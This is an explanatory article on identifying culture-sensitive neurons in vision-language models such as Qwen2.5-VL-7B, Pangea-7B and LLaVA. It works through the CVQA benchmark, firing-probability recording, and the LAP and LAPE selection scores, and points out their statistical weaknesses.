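# Finding culture-specific neurons in vision-language models from activation statistics

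## What a culture-specific neuron is supposed to be

A vision-language model takes an image and text together and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. A culture-specific neuron is a single unit in such a model that responds more to material from one culture than to material from others. Researchers look for these neurons because the models answer questions about some cultures much better than others, and it is unclear where in a model the relevant knowledge is stored. They usually give the model many questions from each culture, record how often each neuron is active, and use a score to rank the neurons for a given culture. They then switch off the highest-ranked neurons and check whether the model's answers about that culture get worse.

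Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) ran this search on three models in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. One of their test questions shows a photograph of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery (unrefined cane sugar), and asks on which occasion people typically eat it. The options are Makar Sankrant, Akshay Tritiya, Rakshabandhan and Kojagiri Pournim. The right answer is Makar Sankrant, a Hindu festival in mid-January when people in the mostly Marathi-speaking state of Maharashtra give each other tilgul.

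All four options are festivals that people in Maharashtra celebrate, so recognizing the photograph as Indian barely helps the model choose between them. It also has to connect the sweet with its festival. A "culture neuron" could contribute at any step, whether that is recognizing the sweet, identifying the scene as Indian, or recalling what happens in January.

### From a photograph to a neuron

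Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered the tilgul question in the study's illustration. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model first resizes an image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into squares 14 pixels on a side. A network called the vision encoder turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers. A second, much smaller network combines the vectors of every four neighboring squares into one vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vectors that represent pieces of text. If the tilgul photograph is 560 by 560 pixels, it yields 1,600 squares and then 400 vectors.

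Each of those 400 vectors is an image token. A text token is a word or a fragment of a word, and it also has a vector. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the image vectors go into the language model's input like any other token. The language-model part, called the decoder, reads the image tokens and the text of the question and options as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

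The decoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, each with attention followed by a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Attention lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. The feed-forward block then works on each vector separately. It expands the vector's 3,584 numbers to 18,944, transforms them, and shrinks the result back to 3,584. The neurons are in the wide middle part.

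All three models in the study use a type of feed-forward block called SwiGLU. It multiplies the incoming vector by two different tables of learned weights, which gives two wide vectors, *u* and *v*. Leaving out some constant terms, the rest is

*g* = SiLU(*u*)

output = (*g* × *v*)*W*

where × multiplies the two vectors position by position and *W* is a third table of weights. SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1 that grows with the number. For an input of 3 the result is about 2.86, and for an input of −3 it is about −0.14. So positive inputs of any size get through nearly whole while negative ones shrink to almost nothing, which is why *g* is known as the gate.

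One neuron is one position in *g*. Suppose a neuron has a gate value of 2.86 at some token in the tilgul photograph, and *v* at the same position is 0.5. The block then adds 1.43 times that neuron's row of *W* to its output. With a gate value of −0.14, it would add −0.07 times the same row, which would barely change the output. Each neuron therefore changes a token's vector along one fixed direction, and the product of its gate value and *v* sets the size and sign of the change.

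Zhao and colleagues count a neuron as firing at a token when its gate value is above zero. To switch a neuron off, they set its gate to zero at every token, which removes its contribution to the output and leaves the rest of the block unchanged. Since *v* can be positive or negative, a neuron that fires on the tilgul photograph may push the model toward Makar Sankrant or away from it.

The decoder has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons each, and the study searches only these 530,432 neurons. It leaves out the attention parts of the decoder and the whole vision encoder, so if the recognition of sesame sweets happens mostly in the encoder, this method will not find it there.

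### The three models

Besides Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the study uses Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. The "7B" means roughly seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Pangea-7B is the natural candidate for a model with cultural knowledge, because its developers designed it for that. Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pangea*, trained it on 6 million examples in 39 languages. To collect culturally relevant images, they had a language model read the short description attached to each web image and judge whether it was closely related to a specific country's culture. They discarded the images that weren't tied to a specific country, about 60% of the total. Pangea's training data was therefore already selected using a definition of culture based on country before anyone searched for culture-specific neurons.

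LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, from January 2024, is the oldest of the three models. LLaVA (2024) trained it on images paired only with English text. Its decoder comes from Mistral-7B, which is unrelated to Alibaba's Qwen models. Pangea's decoder comes from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the direct predecessor of the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so I would count the three models as closer to two independent cases.

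None of the three models is close to perfect on the questions in the study. Guessing among four options gives 25%. With all neurons on, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a median accuracy of about 60% across cultures, and the other two are at about 50%. Accuracy varies widely between cultures. On the questions that Zhao and colleagues set aside for testing, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 40% right for Breton-speaking France and 74% for Chinese-speaking Singapore.

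Newer models have overtaken all three, but the method does not depend on their age. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that has the same three parts (encoder, small joining network, decoder) but also feeds image information directly into several decoder layers.

### What counts as a culture

The questions come from CVQA, a benchmark that Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) built with volunteers from many countries. Contributors had to speak the local language fluently and know the local culture. They chose images, preferably their own photographs, and wrote one to three questions about each. Every question is written in both the local language and English, with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. Answering it should require the image but not the answer options. A second contributor for the same country and language then checked each question.

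The result is 10,374 questions about 5,239 images. They fall into ten subject categories:

- vehicles and transportation
- cooking and food
- people and everyday life
- sports and recreation
- plants and animals
- objects, materials and clothing
- brands and products
- geography, buildings and landmarks
- tradition, art and history
- public figures and pop culture

The organizers did not require a balance between categories, so one country's questions can lean toward food and another's toward landmarks.

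Each question also carries a country–language label, such as India–Marathi for the tilgul question. There are 39 of these pairs, from 30 countries and 31 languages, with at least 200 questions each. Zhao and colleagues turn the 39 pairs into 25 culture groups. They keep 22 pairs as they are and pool the other 17 into three larger groups:

| Group | What it pools | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| India | 6 pairs: Bengali, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu | 1,323 |
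| Indonesia | 4 pairs: Indonesian, Javanese, Minangkabau, Sundanese | 1,160 |
| Spanish | 7 pairs: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Spain, Uruguay | 2,058 |
| 22 single pairs | nothing | 200 to 405 each |

They pooled some pairs to study the effect of grouping, but did not apply a uniform rule. Two groups follow the country and one follows the language. Ethiopia stays split into Amharic and Oromo. Chinese-language questions from China and Singapore stay separate, while Spanish-language questions from Argentina and Spain are grouped together. Urdu questions from India count as Indian, and those from Pakistan form their own group. These choices are defensible for an experiment, but a neuron "for" one of these groups is specific to a category the researchers defined, and a different grouping would identify different neurons.

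The tilgul question shows how loosely the categories match cultures. In the main experiment it counts as Indian, along with questions from Tamil and Bengali speakers, which dilutes whatever is particular to Maharashtra. People in Bihar, in eastern India, eat a very similar sesame and jaggery sweet at the same festival. Sri Lanka, which is a separate group, also has a sesame and jaggery sweet, usually with coconut. A neuron that responds to the look of such sweets would not follow any of the boundaries in the table.

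In this benchmark, "India–Marathi culture" means about 200 questions chosen and written by at most three people, the limit the instructions set for each country–language pair. Romero and colleagues use local common knowledge as a proxy for culture, and they acknowledge that this knowledge varies between cities and generations within a country. They also warn that contributors in some regions wrote simpler questions than those in others, which makes direct comparison between regions unreliable.

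This is normal for the field. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, found that dataset builders rely more on coarse stand-ins than on established social science frameworks. Zhao and colleagues also give the models only the English versions of the questions, to avoid finding neurons for languages. That is sensible, but it removes most of what a Marathi speaker would call culture in the language itself and leaves mainly knowledge of things one can photograph.

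### Selective, needed, exclusive

"Culture-specific" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often not evidence for another.

A neuron is selective for a culture if it fires more often on questions from that culture than on questions from elsewhere. For example, a neuron that fires on 30% of the tokens in the Indian questions and 10% of those in every other group is selective for India. Selectivity in this sense depends only on firing counts and on which groups are compared. CVQA has no questions from Nepal, Bangladesh, the United States or Britain, so a neuron that is selective for India among these 25 groups might fire just as often on photographs from Nepal.

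A neuron is needed if answers get worse without it. A selective neuron may fail this test, for example because other neurons carry the same information, or because *v* is near zero whenever the gate opens. A neuron can also be needed without being selective. One that helps the model match what it has recognized to one of the four options would be needed as much for questions about Norwegian skiing as for the tilgul question. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* studies language models without vision and distinguishes neurons that contribute to cultural understanding regardless of the culture from neurons tied to a single culture. To be needed in a culture-specific way, a neuron has to be one whose removal harms answers about its own culture more than answers about other cultures.

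In practice, researchers test this on sets of neurons. Zhao and colleagues switch off 1% of the decoder's neurons at a time, or about 5,300 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the answers get worse, the set was needed, but most of the neurons in it may still have been irrelevant.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate such a test with the tilgul question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picks Makar Sankrant with every neuron on, and still does after they switch off a random 1%. When they instead switch off neurons selected for cultural sensitivity, the answer changes to Rakshabandhan with one selection score and Akshay Tritiya with another. The model seems to have lost one piece of cultural knowledge while still understanding the task, but a single question can't establish that. When they selected neurons for Marathi alone and switched them off, accuracy on the 101 Marathi test questions rose by 4.0 points. Only averages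 over many questions and cultures can show whether the neurons are needed.

A neuron is exclusive if it does nothing but respond to one culture. This is what "the India neuron" suggests to most people, and it is by far the hardest claim to support. It would require showing that the neuron stays inactive while the model reads charts, writes code and describes photographs of cats. The study did not test this and does not claim it. It looks for neurons with a relative preference, "without implying that these neurons are exclusively dedicated to culture", and calls them culture-sensitive for the same reason. It claims that some neurons fire more for one culture than for others, and that switching these off hurts performance on that culture's questions more than on the rest. A neuron that responds to sesame sweets wherever they appear could satisfy both claims, provided that sesame sweets appear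 more often in the Indian questions.

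## Firing probability, the number behind the scores

To claim that a neuron fires more for India than for Norway, researchers need one number for each neuron and culture. Zhao and colleagues use the firing probability, P(c), which is the share of all tokens in culture *c*'s questions on which the neuron fires. They calculate three of their four selection scores (LAP, LAPE and CAS) from P(c) and the fourth (MAD) from a closely related quantity, so none of the scores can include information that the recording misses.

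### How the recording works

The researchers first split the questions in half. They use the identification half, 5,178 questions, to record firing. They keep the evaluation half, 5,196 questions, to test what happens when they switch neurons off. Each identification question then goes through the same steps:

1. The model receives the image, the question, the four options and a fixed instruction to reply with nothing but the text of the correct option.
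2. A program searches the reply for the options and takes the last one it finds as the model's answer. If that answer is wrong, the question drops out of the recording.
3. If the answer is right, the program sets aside padding (filler tokens that make inputs equally long) and special markers, such as the ones that show where the image begins and ends.
4. At each remaining token, the program checks which neurons have a gate value above zero. It adds 1 to the count K(c) of every neuron that does, and it adds the number of remaining tokens to the culture's total, T(c).

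After the last question, each neuron's firing probability is

P(c) = K(c) / T(c)

Suppose a culture has only two correctly answered questions, one with 480 tokens and one with 1,280. A neuron fires on 48 tokens of the shorter question (10%) and 320 tokens of the longer one (25%). Its firing probability, P(c), is 368/1,760, or about 21%. A plain average over the two questions would give 17.5%. P(c) is higher because the longer question's extra tokens give it more weight.

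The recording uses only the sign of the gate value, treats all tokens alike, and leaves out questions that the model got wrong. Each of these choices could change which neurons look culture-specific.

### What the sign leaves out

Gate values of 0.01 and 5 both count as firing once. A gate value of −0.2 counts as not firing, although it lets through twenty times as much as 0.01 does, with the opposite sign. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a single negative gate value can't have much effect. But most gate values are negative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, a September 2026 study of models without vision, found that only about 25% of gate values in Llama-3.1-8B are positive.

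Zhao and colleagues also record each neuron's activation strength by summing its positive gate values, but only MAD uses that sum. None of their scores use negative values.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tests how much information is lost by counting only the sign of a neuron's gate value. The study looks for language-specific neurons, which are an easier target than culture-specific ones, but the gate and the definition of firing are the same. Its starting point is that a neuron can fire equally often on two languages while its gate values lie in clearly separate ranges. For example, a neuron might have gate values near 1 on English text and near 4 on French text. It would fire on every token in both languages, so its firing probability would be 100% for each, and no score based on firing probability could distinguish them.

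To find such neurons, the researchers ran 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through the model. For each neuron, they made a 400-bin histogram of gate values per language and measured how much each pair of histograms overlapped. They then split the languages into the two groups whose histograms overlapped least. In Llama-3.1-8B, they kept a neuron only if no histogram in one group shared more than about 40% of its area with any histogram in the other. If a group contained only one language, they counted the neuron as specific to that language.

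This gave them 2,972 single-language neurons. LAPE, the entropy score that Zhao and colleagues also use, selected 4,587 neurons in the same model but left out 1,983 of the 2,972. The researchers then replaced the gate values of each language's neurons with their average on the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Averaged over the seven languages, this damaged the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as it did with LAPE's selection. Shifting randomly chosen neurons by an equal distance did about 1% as much damage, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the result.

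The difference is clearest in English. LAPE found 61 English neurons, and replacing their values had almost no effect. The histogram method found 188, and replacing their values cut the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to roughly a quarter of what it was. About 70% of these neurons have a negative average gate value on English text, so counting positive values makes them look mostly inactive.

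Setting the same 188 neurons to zero did almost no damage because their gate values on English text are already close to zero. This matters for the culture study because Zhao and colleagues switch neurons off by setting the gate to zero. If a neuron's gate is slightly negative on Indian questions and clearly positive on all others, its firing probability for India will be low and switching it off will barely affect the Indian questions, so both the scores and the switching-off test would miss it.

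How often this happens with cultures is unknown, but the language results suggest it may be uncommon. In the three models for which the study gives figures, 63% to 72% of the English neurons have a negative average on English, but the share is never above 9% for the other six languages. English dominates the training of most such models, so if there is a cultural equivalent, I'd expect it to be the model's default culture, perhaps that of the United States, which CVQA doesn't cover. The histogram method's advantage also shrinks when researchers set neurons to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing LAPE's neurons does more damage for Chinese and Japanese than zeroing the histogram method's neurons, partly because the histogram method assigns most Chinese neurons to Chinese and Japanese jointly. Losing information about firing strength looks like the more general problem, since it affects any neuron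 that fires for every culture but more strongly for one.

The sign count is informative only at the gate, before the gate value is multiplied by *v*. The product is what the neuron contributes to the output, but in both of the study's main models it is positive 50% of the time in every layer, to within 0.2 percentage points. Counting signs at the gate measures how often a neuron opens, but not how much it then contributes.

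### Most tokens come from the image

Every token adds 1 to T(c), whether it is part of a festival's name in the text or a patch of tablecloth in the image. The ratio of text to image tokens depends on how a model turns images into tokens.

*VTCBench* (2025) gives a formula for Qwen2.5-VL that turns a photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels into 1,200 tokens, and the same photograph at half the height and width into 300. LLaVA-v1.6 cuts an image into at most four tiles and adds a reduced version of the whole image. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) gives 576 tokens for each tile and for the reduced version, for a maximum of 2,880. Yue and colleagues built Pangea on the LLaVA-v1.6 architecture, so its maximum should be the same.

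The text is much shorter. Zhao and colleagues wrap each question in 29 fixed words, and the question and options are usually brief, so 80 text tokens is a reasonable guess for the total. Suppose a neuron fires only on the name of one festival, which is three tokens long and appears once in every question. This overstates how often such a neuron would fire, since no festival appears in every question about India.

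| Model and image | Image tokens | Text share of all tokens | P of the festival neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 560 × 420 pixels | 300 | 21% | 0.79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1,120 × 840 pixels | 1,200 | 6.3% | 0.23% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 or Pangea, largest case | 2,880 | 2.7% | 0.10% |

If the festival came up in one question out of ten, the 0.23% would fall to 0.02%. A neuron that fires on foliage would reach about 31% if foliage filled a third of each photograph. LAP, LAPE and MAD also discard firing probabilities below the 95th percentile, so a neuron that responded only to Makar Sankrant would never enter their rankings. These scores are much better suited to finding neurons that respond to the general look of a place than neurons that respond to a single festival.

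*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* makes the same objection to firing-based methods in text models, that cultural content, unlike language, isn't present in every token. Averaging over the tokens of a French article makes sense when the target is French, because the whole article is in French. But a question about tilgul has only a few tokens about the sweet and the festival, and many about a plate. The study instead scores each neuron by its estimated effect on the answer and takes the highest value over all tokens, so that a brief but important response isn't averaged away. Even with that measure, the top Iran-specific neuron in one model had a positive score on only 38% of the questions about Iran.

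The objection applies only partly to images, because architecture, clothing, vegetation and script can fill much of a photograph, and attention can carry a cultural cue to many later tokens. But there is little reason to give an image token the same weight as a text token. People delete image tokens to make these models faster partly because text tokens are "more information intensive" (*Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models*, 2025).

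Pooling can also make a neuron look culture-specific when it isn't. Suppose a neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B never fires on images and fires on half of all text tokens, whatever the culture. If one country's photographs are 560 by 420 pixels, the neuron's firing probability for that country is about 10.5%. If another country's photographs are 1,120 by 840 pixels, it is about 3.1%. The first probability is more than three times the second only because the images differ in size. Zhao and colleagues report the number of questions per culture but not the number of tokens, so it is hard to tell how much this affects their rankings. Calculating separate firing probabilities for image and text tokens would avoid the problem.

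Input order also matters because the image usually comes before the question and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The gate values on the image tokens therefore don't depend on the question. With 1,200 image tokens and 80 text tokens, about 94% of the tokens counted in the firing probability are image tokens. In the tilgul example, their gate values can reflect how the sweet looks, but not the choice between four festivals.

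### Keeping only the correct answers

Zhao and colleagues leave out wrongly answered questions to reduce noise. They assume that neurons relevant to a culture show a distinctive pattern when the model answers questions about that culture correctly. This is plausible for neurons that store knowledge, since a model that has never learned when people eat tilgul may have no neuron that stores this fact.

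However, the filter also keeps correct answers that were lucky guesses, and with four options there can be many of them. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right, and that it either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. Random picks are wrong three times as often as they are right, so the 60 wrong answers imply about 20 lucky ones. About half of the 40 correct answers that enter the recording are therefore guesses.

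The same calculation works for the real data. Multiplying each culture's accuracy on the identification half by its number of questions gives the number that survive the filter, and dividing the number of wrong answers by three gives the expected number of lucky guesses:

| Model and culture group | Questions | Accuracy | Correct answers kept | Expected lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Spanish | 1,027 | 58.7% | 603 | 141 |
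| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, India | 661 | 68.1% | 450 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Japan | 101 | 38.6% | 39 | 21 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, Japan | 101 | 30.7% | 31 | 23 |
| Pangea-7B, Japan | 101 | 21.8% | 22 | 26 |

Pangea's accuracy on Japan is below the 25% that random guessing would give, so the expected number of correct guesses exceeds its 22 correct answers, all of which could be luck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered perhaps 18 Japan questions from knowledge, compared with more than 450 in the pooled Spanish group. The scores nevertheless compare the resulting firing probabilities as if they were equally reliable.

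An answer can combine knowledge and guessing. A model may recognize enough of a photograph to rule out two options and then choose between the other two at random, so some "lucky" answers may still involve cultural knowledge. Even so, when a model does badly on a culture, a correct answer is weak evidence that it knew anything, so the filter can't reliably select answers based on cultural knowledge.

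Zhao and colleagues ran into this with Pangea's Japan neurons. Switching them off changed the model's answers in a different pattern than for other cultures. They concluded that this was likely because Pangea's accuracy on the Japanese identification questions was very low, which left too few correct answers to build up a culture-specific signal.

These samples are smaller than their token totals suggest. If every image reaches Pangea's maximum of 2,880 tokens, 22 questions with 80 text tokens each give a T(c) of about 65,000, not far below the 100,000 tokens per language in the histogram study. But the 65,000 tokens come from at most 22 photographs, and neighboring tokens in a photograph often show the same object, such as a wall or a bowl of rice. There may be even fewer photographs, because CVQA has about two questions per image. When the image comes first in the input, two questions about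 one photograph produce identical firing on all its image tokens. A single unusual photograph can therefore shift P(c) noticeably, and a ranking based on so few photographs may change with a different draw of questions.

It isn't clear that the filter's benefits outweigh this drawback. A photograph of a Japanese street can help find neurons that are merely selective for Japan even if the model answered the question about it incorrectly. The gate values on the image tokens would have been the same if the answer had been correct. For the large majority of tokens, the filter changes which photographs count but doesn't separate successful from unsuccessful processing.

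For neurons that store knowledge, *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* uses a softer rule, weighting each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A confident correct answer then counts for much more than one that barely beat the other options, and a question the model narrowly missed still counts.

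## Scores based on frequency and concentration: LAP and LAPE

After the recording, each neuron has 25 firing probabilities, one per culture group. A score then ranks the neurons for a single target culture. LAP (activation probability) uses only the neuron's firing probability for that culture. LAPE (activation probability entropy) measures how uneven a neuron's firing is across all cultures.

Five invented neurons and four invented cultures, A to D, show how the two scores behave. The numbers are firing probabilities:

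| Neuron | Behavior | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | almost always on | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| N2 | rare but selective | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| N3 | clearly prefers A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| N4 | active for two related cultures | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| N5 | quiet for A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

N3 comes closest to what most people would mean by a neuron for A. It fires often, and twice as often for A as for any other culture. N2 is more selective for A in relative terms, but it fires on only 8% of A's tokens. N4 could be a neuron that responds to sesame sweets, if A and B are countries where people eat them.

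### LAP: how often a neuron fires

The formula is just the firing probability:

LAP(c) = P(c)

For culture A, N1 ranks first with 0.92, followed by N3 and N4, which tie at 0.60. Zhao and colleagues break ties by the gap between the target culture's firing probability and the highest firing probability among the other cultures. The gap is 0.30 for N3 and 0.02 for N4, so N3 ranks second. LAP compares cultures only when it breaks ties, and exact ties are rare in real data.

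N1 also ranks first for B, C and D. A neuron that is active nearly all the time ranks at the top of every culture's list, whatever its function. If a real model has many such neurons, LAP will select mostly the same ones for India as for Norway, and switching them off should reduce the model's performance on both cultures about equally.

Discarding firing probabilities below the 95th percentile doesn't help with this, because LAP selects only the top 1% of neurons for each culture, and these are almost always above that threshold.

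### LAPE: how concentrated the firing is

LAPE first converts a neuron's firing probabilities into shares that add up to 1:

share(c) = P(c) / (sum of P over all cultures)

It then takes the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly a whole divides into parts:

LAPE = −Σ share(c) × ln share(c)

N3's firing probabilities add up to 1.5, so its shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Its score is 0.3665 for A plus 0.9657 for the other three, or 1.332 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The lowest possible score is 0, for a neuron that fires for one culture only. The highest with four cultures is ln 4, or 1.386, for a neuron that fires equally for all of them. Raising *e* to the power of the score gives an effective number of cultures, which is easier to read:

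| Neuron | Shares of A, B, C, D | LAPE | Effective number of cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 73%, 9%, 9%, 9% | 0.886 | 2.4 |
| N4 | 38%, 37%, 13%, 13% | 1.259 | 3.5 |
| N5 | 6%, 31%, 31%, 31% | 1.264 | 3.5 |
| N3 | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.332 | 3.8 |
| N1 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.386 | 4.0 |

LAPE puts N1 last, which fixes the main problem with LAP. But N2 comes first, because the shares don't reflect how often a neuron fires overall. A neuron that fired a hundred times less often than N2 in every culture would get the same score. LAPE therefore needs a minimum firing probability. If a neuron has to reach 0.4 for at least one culture, N2 drops out and the other four stay.

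That still leaves N4 and N5 ahead of N3. For N4 this is reasonable if the goal is to find neurons that respond to few cultures, though N4 barely tells A from B. N5 is a stranger case, since all it does is fall silent for A. Its position comes from the way entropy treats differences. When a neuron's firing probabilities don't vary too much,

LAPE ≈ ln *n* − ½ (*s*/*m*)²

where *n* is the number of cultures, *m* is the neuron's average firing probability and *s* is the standard deviation across cultures. The standard deviation squares every difference, so a culture far below the average lowers the score just as one far above it does. More cultures don't change this. If N3 and N5 kept their pattern across 25 cultures, with A as the exception and 24 others alike, N3 would score 3.205 and N5 3.200.

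The approximation also shows how small the differences in score can be. Zhao and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each neuron's activity across culture groups, which averages 0.015 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If that figure refers to firing probabilities, a neuron with that standard deviation and an average firing probability of 0.5 would score 3.2184, just below the maximum of 3.2189 for 25 cultures. Sampling noise alone could produce a spread that large in a small group. If the share of tokens on which a neuron fires varies by 0.1 from one photograph to the next, its average over the 39 Japan questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly is uncertain by about 0.016, even if every question has its own photograph.

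### From languages to images

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced LAPE in *Language-Specific Neurons* to identify the neurons a text model relies on for a particular language. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. They also required each neuron's firing probability to exceed the 95th percentile for at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B that threshold was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of that language's tokens.

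A selected neuron then counted as specific to every language for which it exceeded the threshold. With the toy threshold of 0.4, this rule would assign N4 to A and B, and N5 to B, C and D but not A. The rule thus identifies the languages a neuron is specific to, which the entropy score alone cannot do.

LAPE worked well for languages. When Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, while its rating of the Vietnamese answers only went from 3.70 to 3.64. The model answered one simplified Chinese question in traditional characters with stray English. The researchers also tested a baseline, LAP, which selects all neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens. Its selections in LLaMA-2 7B showed no clear language pattern.

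Neurons like N4 turned out to be common. Switching off the French neurons lowered the French rating from 4.19 to 2.50, but also the Spanish rating from 3.51 to 2.29. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports an even closer pair in Llama-3.1-8B, where Swedish and Danish share 290 selected neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Several culture groups in CVQA are at least as close, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, or the Chinese-language questions from China and Singapore. A score that can select neurons like N4 will probably give such groups overlapping masks.

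In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied LAPE to vision-language models, replacing languages with five visual domains: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving scenes, and satellite or aerial photographs. One of their two models was a version of LLaVA-v1.6, a close relative of the LLaVA model in the culture study. They used roughly equal numbers of tokens for each domain. Because firing patterns differ between the vision encoder, the decoder and the small network connecting the two, they selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores separately in each part.

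Here too, many neurons must belong to two or more domains. The counts for the five domains add up to 5,677, but 1% of the decoder's roughly 352,000 neurons is only about 3,500.

Switching off each domain's neurons in all three parts of the LLaVA model had modest effects on that domain:

| Domain | Score with all neurons | Score without the domain's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 | 73.5 |
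| Medical images | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| Driving scenes | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Satellite and aerial photographs | 42.5 | 38.5 |
| Documents | 59.2 | 57.0 |

The improvement on driving scenes is probably noise. Switching off only the 13 driving neurons in the joining network changed the decoder's final vectors by 0.0% to one decimal place, yet the driving score rose by the same 3.6 points. Switching off the neurons in the decoder had surprisingly little effect, changing the final vectors by at most 0.1%, whereas switching off randomly chosen neurons across all three parts changed them by 8% to 33%, depending on the domain.

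Huo and colleagues conclude that the models don't make full use of domain-specific information, but LAPE may instead have selected neurons that contribute little. The accuracy tests don't show which explanation is right, because each domain's neurons were tested only on that domain and without a random baseline. Either way, the result was a reason for caution in applying LAPE to cultures, because a photograph of an Indian sweet differs far less from one of a Sri Lankan sweet than a satellite image does from a scanned document.

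In 2025 researchers began using LAPE to find culture-specific neurons, first in text models and then in vision-language models. In the text models, they also had to separate culture from language.

### How a score becomes a mask

In the original method, entropy makes the main selection. Zhao and colleagues use it only to narrow down the candidates, and firing probability makes the final choice. The published version of their study describes three steps:

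1. Remove every neuron whose highest firing probability is below the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities.
2. From the remaining neurons, keep a pool with the lowest entropy. The size of the pool is a fraction ρ = min(1, 5*r*), where *r* is the share of neurons to switch off. With *r* = 1%, ρ is 5%.
3. For each culture separately, rank the pool by firing probability for that culture and take neurons from the top until the mask contains 1% of all decoder neurons.

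The size of the pool has a large effect on the result. In the toy example, N2 has already dropped out at the threshold of 0.4. If each culture's mask has room for one neuron, these are the masks for every possible pool:

| Neurons in the pool | Mask for A | Mask for B | Mask for C | Mask for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | N4 | N4 | N4 | N4 |
| N4, N5 | N4 | N4 | N5 | N5 |
| N4, N5, N3 | N4 | N4 | N5 | N5 |
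| N4, N5, N3, N1 | N1 | N1 | N1 | N1 |

With the smallest pool, every culture gets N4, even C and D, for which N4 rarely fires. With the largest pool, every culture gets N1, as under LAP. N3 never appears in a mask. When it enters the pool, it ties with N4 for culture A, and the tie-break given in the first version of the study selects N4 because it has lower entropy.

The real pool could be at either extreme, depending on what the 5% in step 2 refers to. The pool estimates here are calculated from the description, not measured in the study, and assume that most neurons fire about equally often for all cultures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 530,432 decoder neurons, so a 1% mask contains 5,304. If all cultures had identical profiles, exactly 5% of neurons would pass the filter in step 1. With small differences between cultures, slightly more would pass, say 5.2%, or about 27,580.

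If the pool is 5% of the neurons that passed, it contains about 1,380 neurons, far too few to fill a mask of 5,304. Every culture's mask therefore contains the whole pool, and all 25 masks are identical. This result doesn't depend much on the assumption about similar profiles, because the pool could fill a mask only if at least 20% of all neurons passed the filter.

If the pool is instead 5% of all neurons, it contains about 26,520 and leaves out only about 1,060 of those that passed the filter. Entropy then has little influence on the selection, which depends almost entirely on firing probability. Even if LAP would have chosen all the excluded neurons, at least 80% of its mask would remain. This conclusion depends on the number of neurons assumed to pass the filter. If 10% passed, entropy would remove half of them.

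A later study with the same first author, *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026), supports the larger pool. It applies the same family of scores to emotions in generated speech, and its formula for the pool multiplies min(1, 5*r*) by the total number of neurons. With 0.5% of neurons selected, the pool is 2.5% of the total. At least 5% pass the filter, so entropy influenced which neurons were selected. LAPE still didn't separate the emotions. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, amplifying the neurons for the requested emotion raised the share of outputs with that emotion by 1.8 percentage points, according to an automatic judge, but amplifying the neurons for a different emotion raised it by 2.2.

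The culture results don't fit either extreme neatly. LAPE's masks have slightly different average effects on their own culture and on others, whereas identical masks would have exactly the same effect on both. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, LAPE's masks also change far fewer answers than LAP's, though masks close to LAP's should change about as many. The masks could still be close to LAP's if the few always-on neurons that entropy removes cause most of LAP's damage. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B the two scores look alike, since both favor the first and last layers and mostly skip layers 21 to 27.

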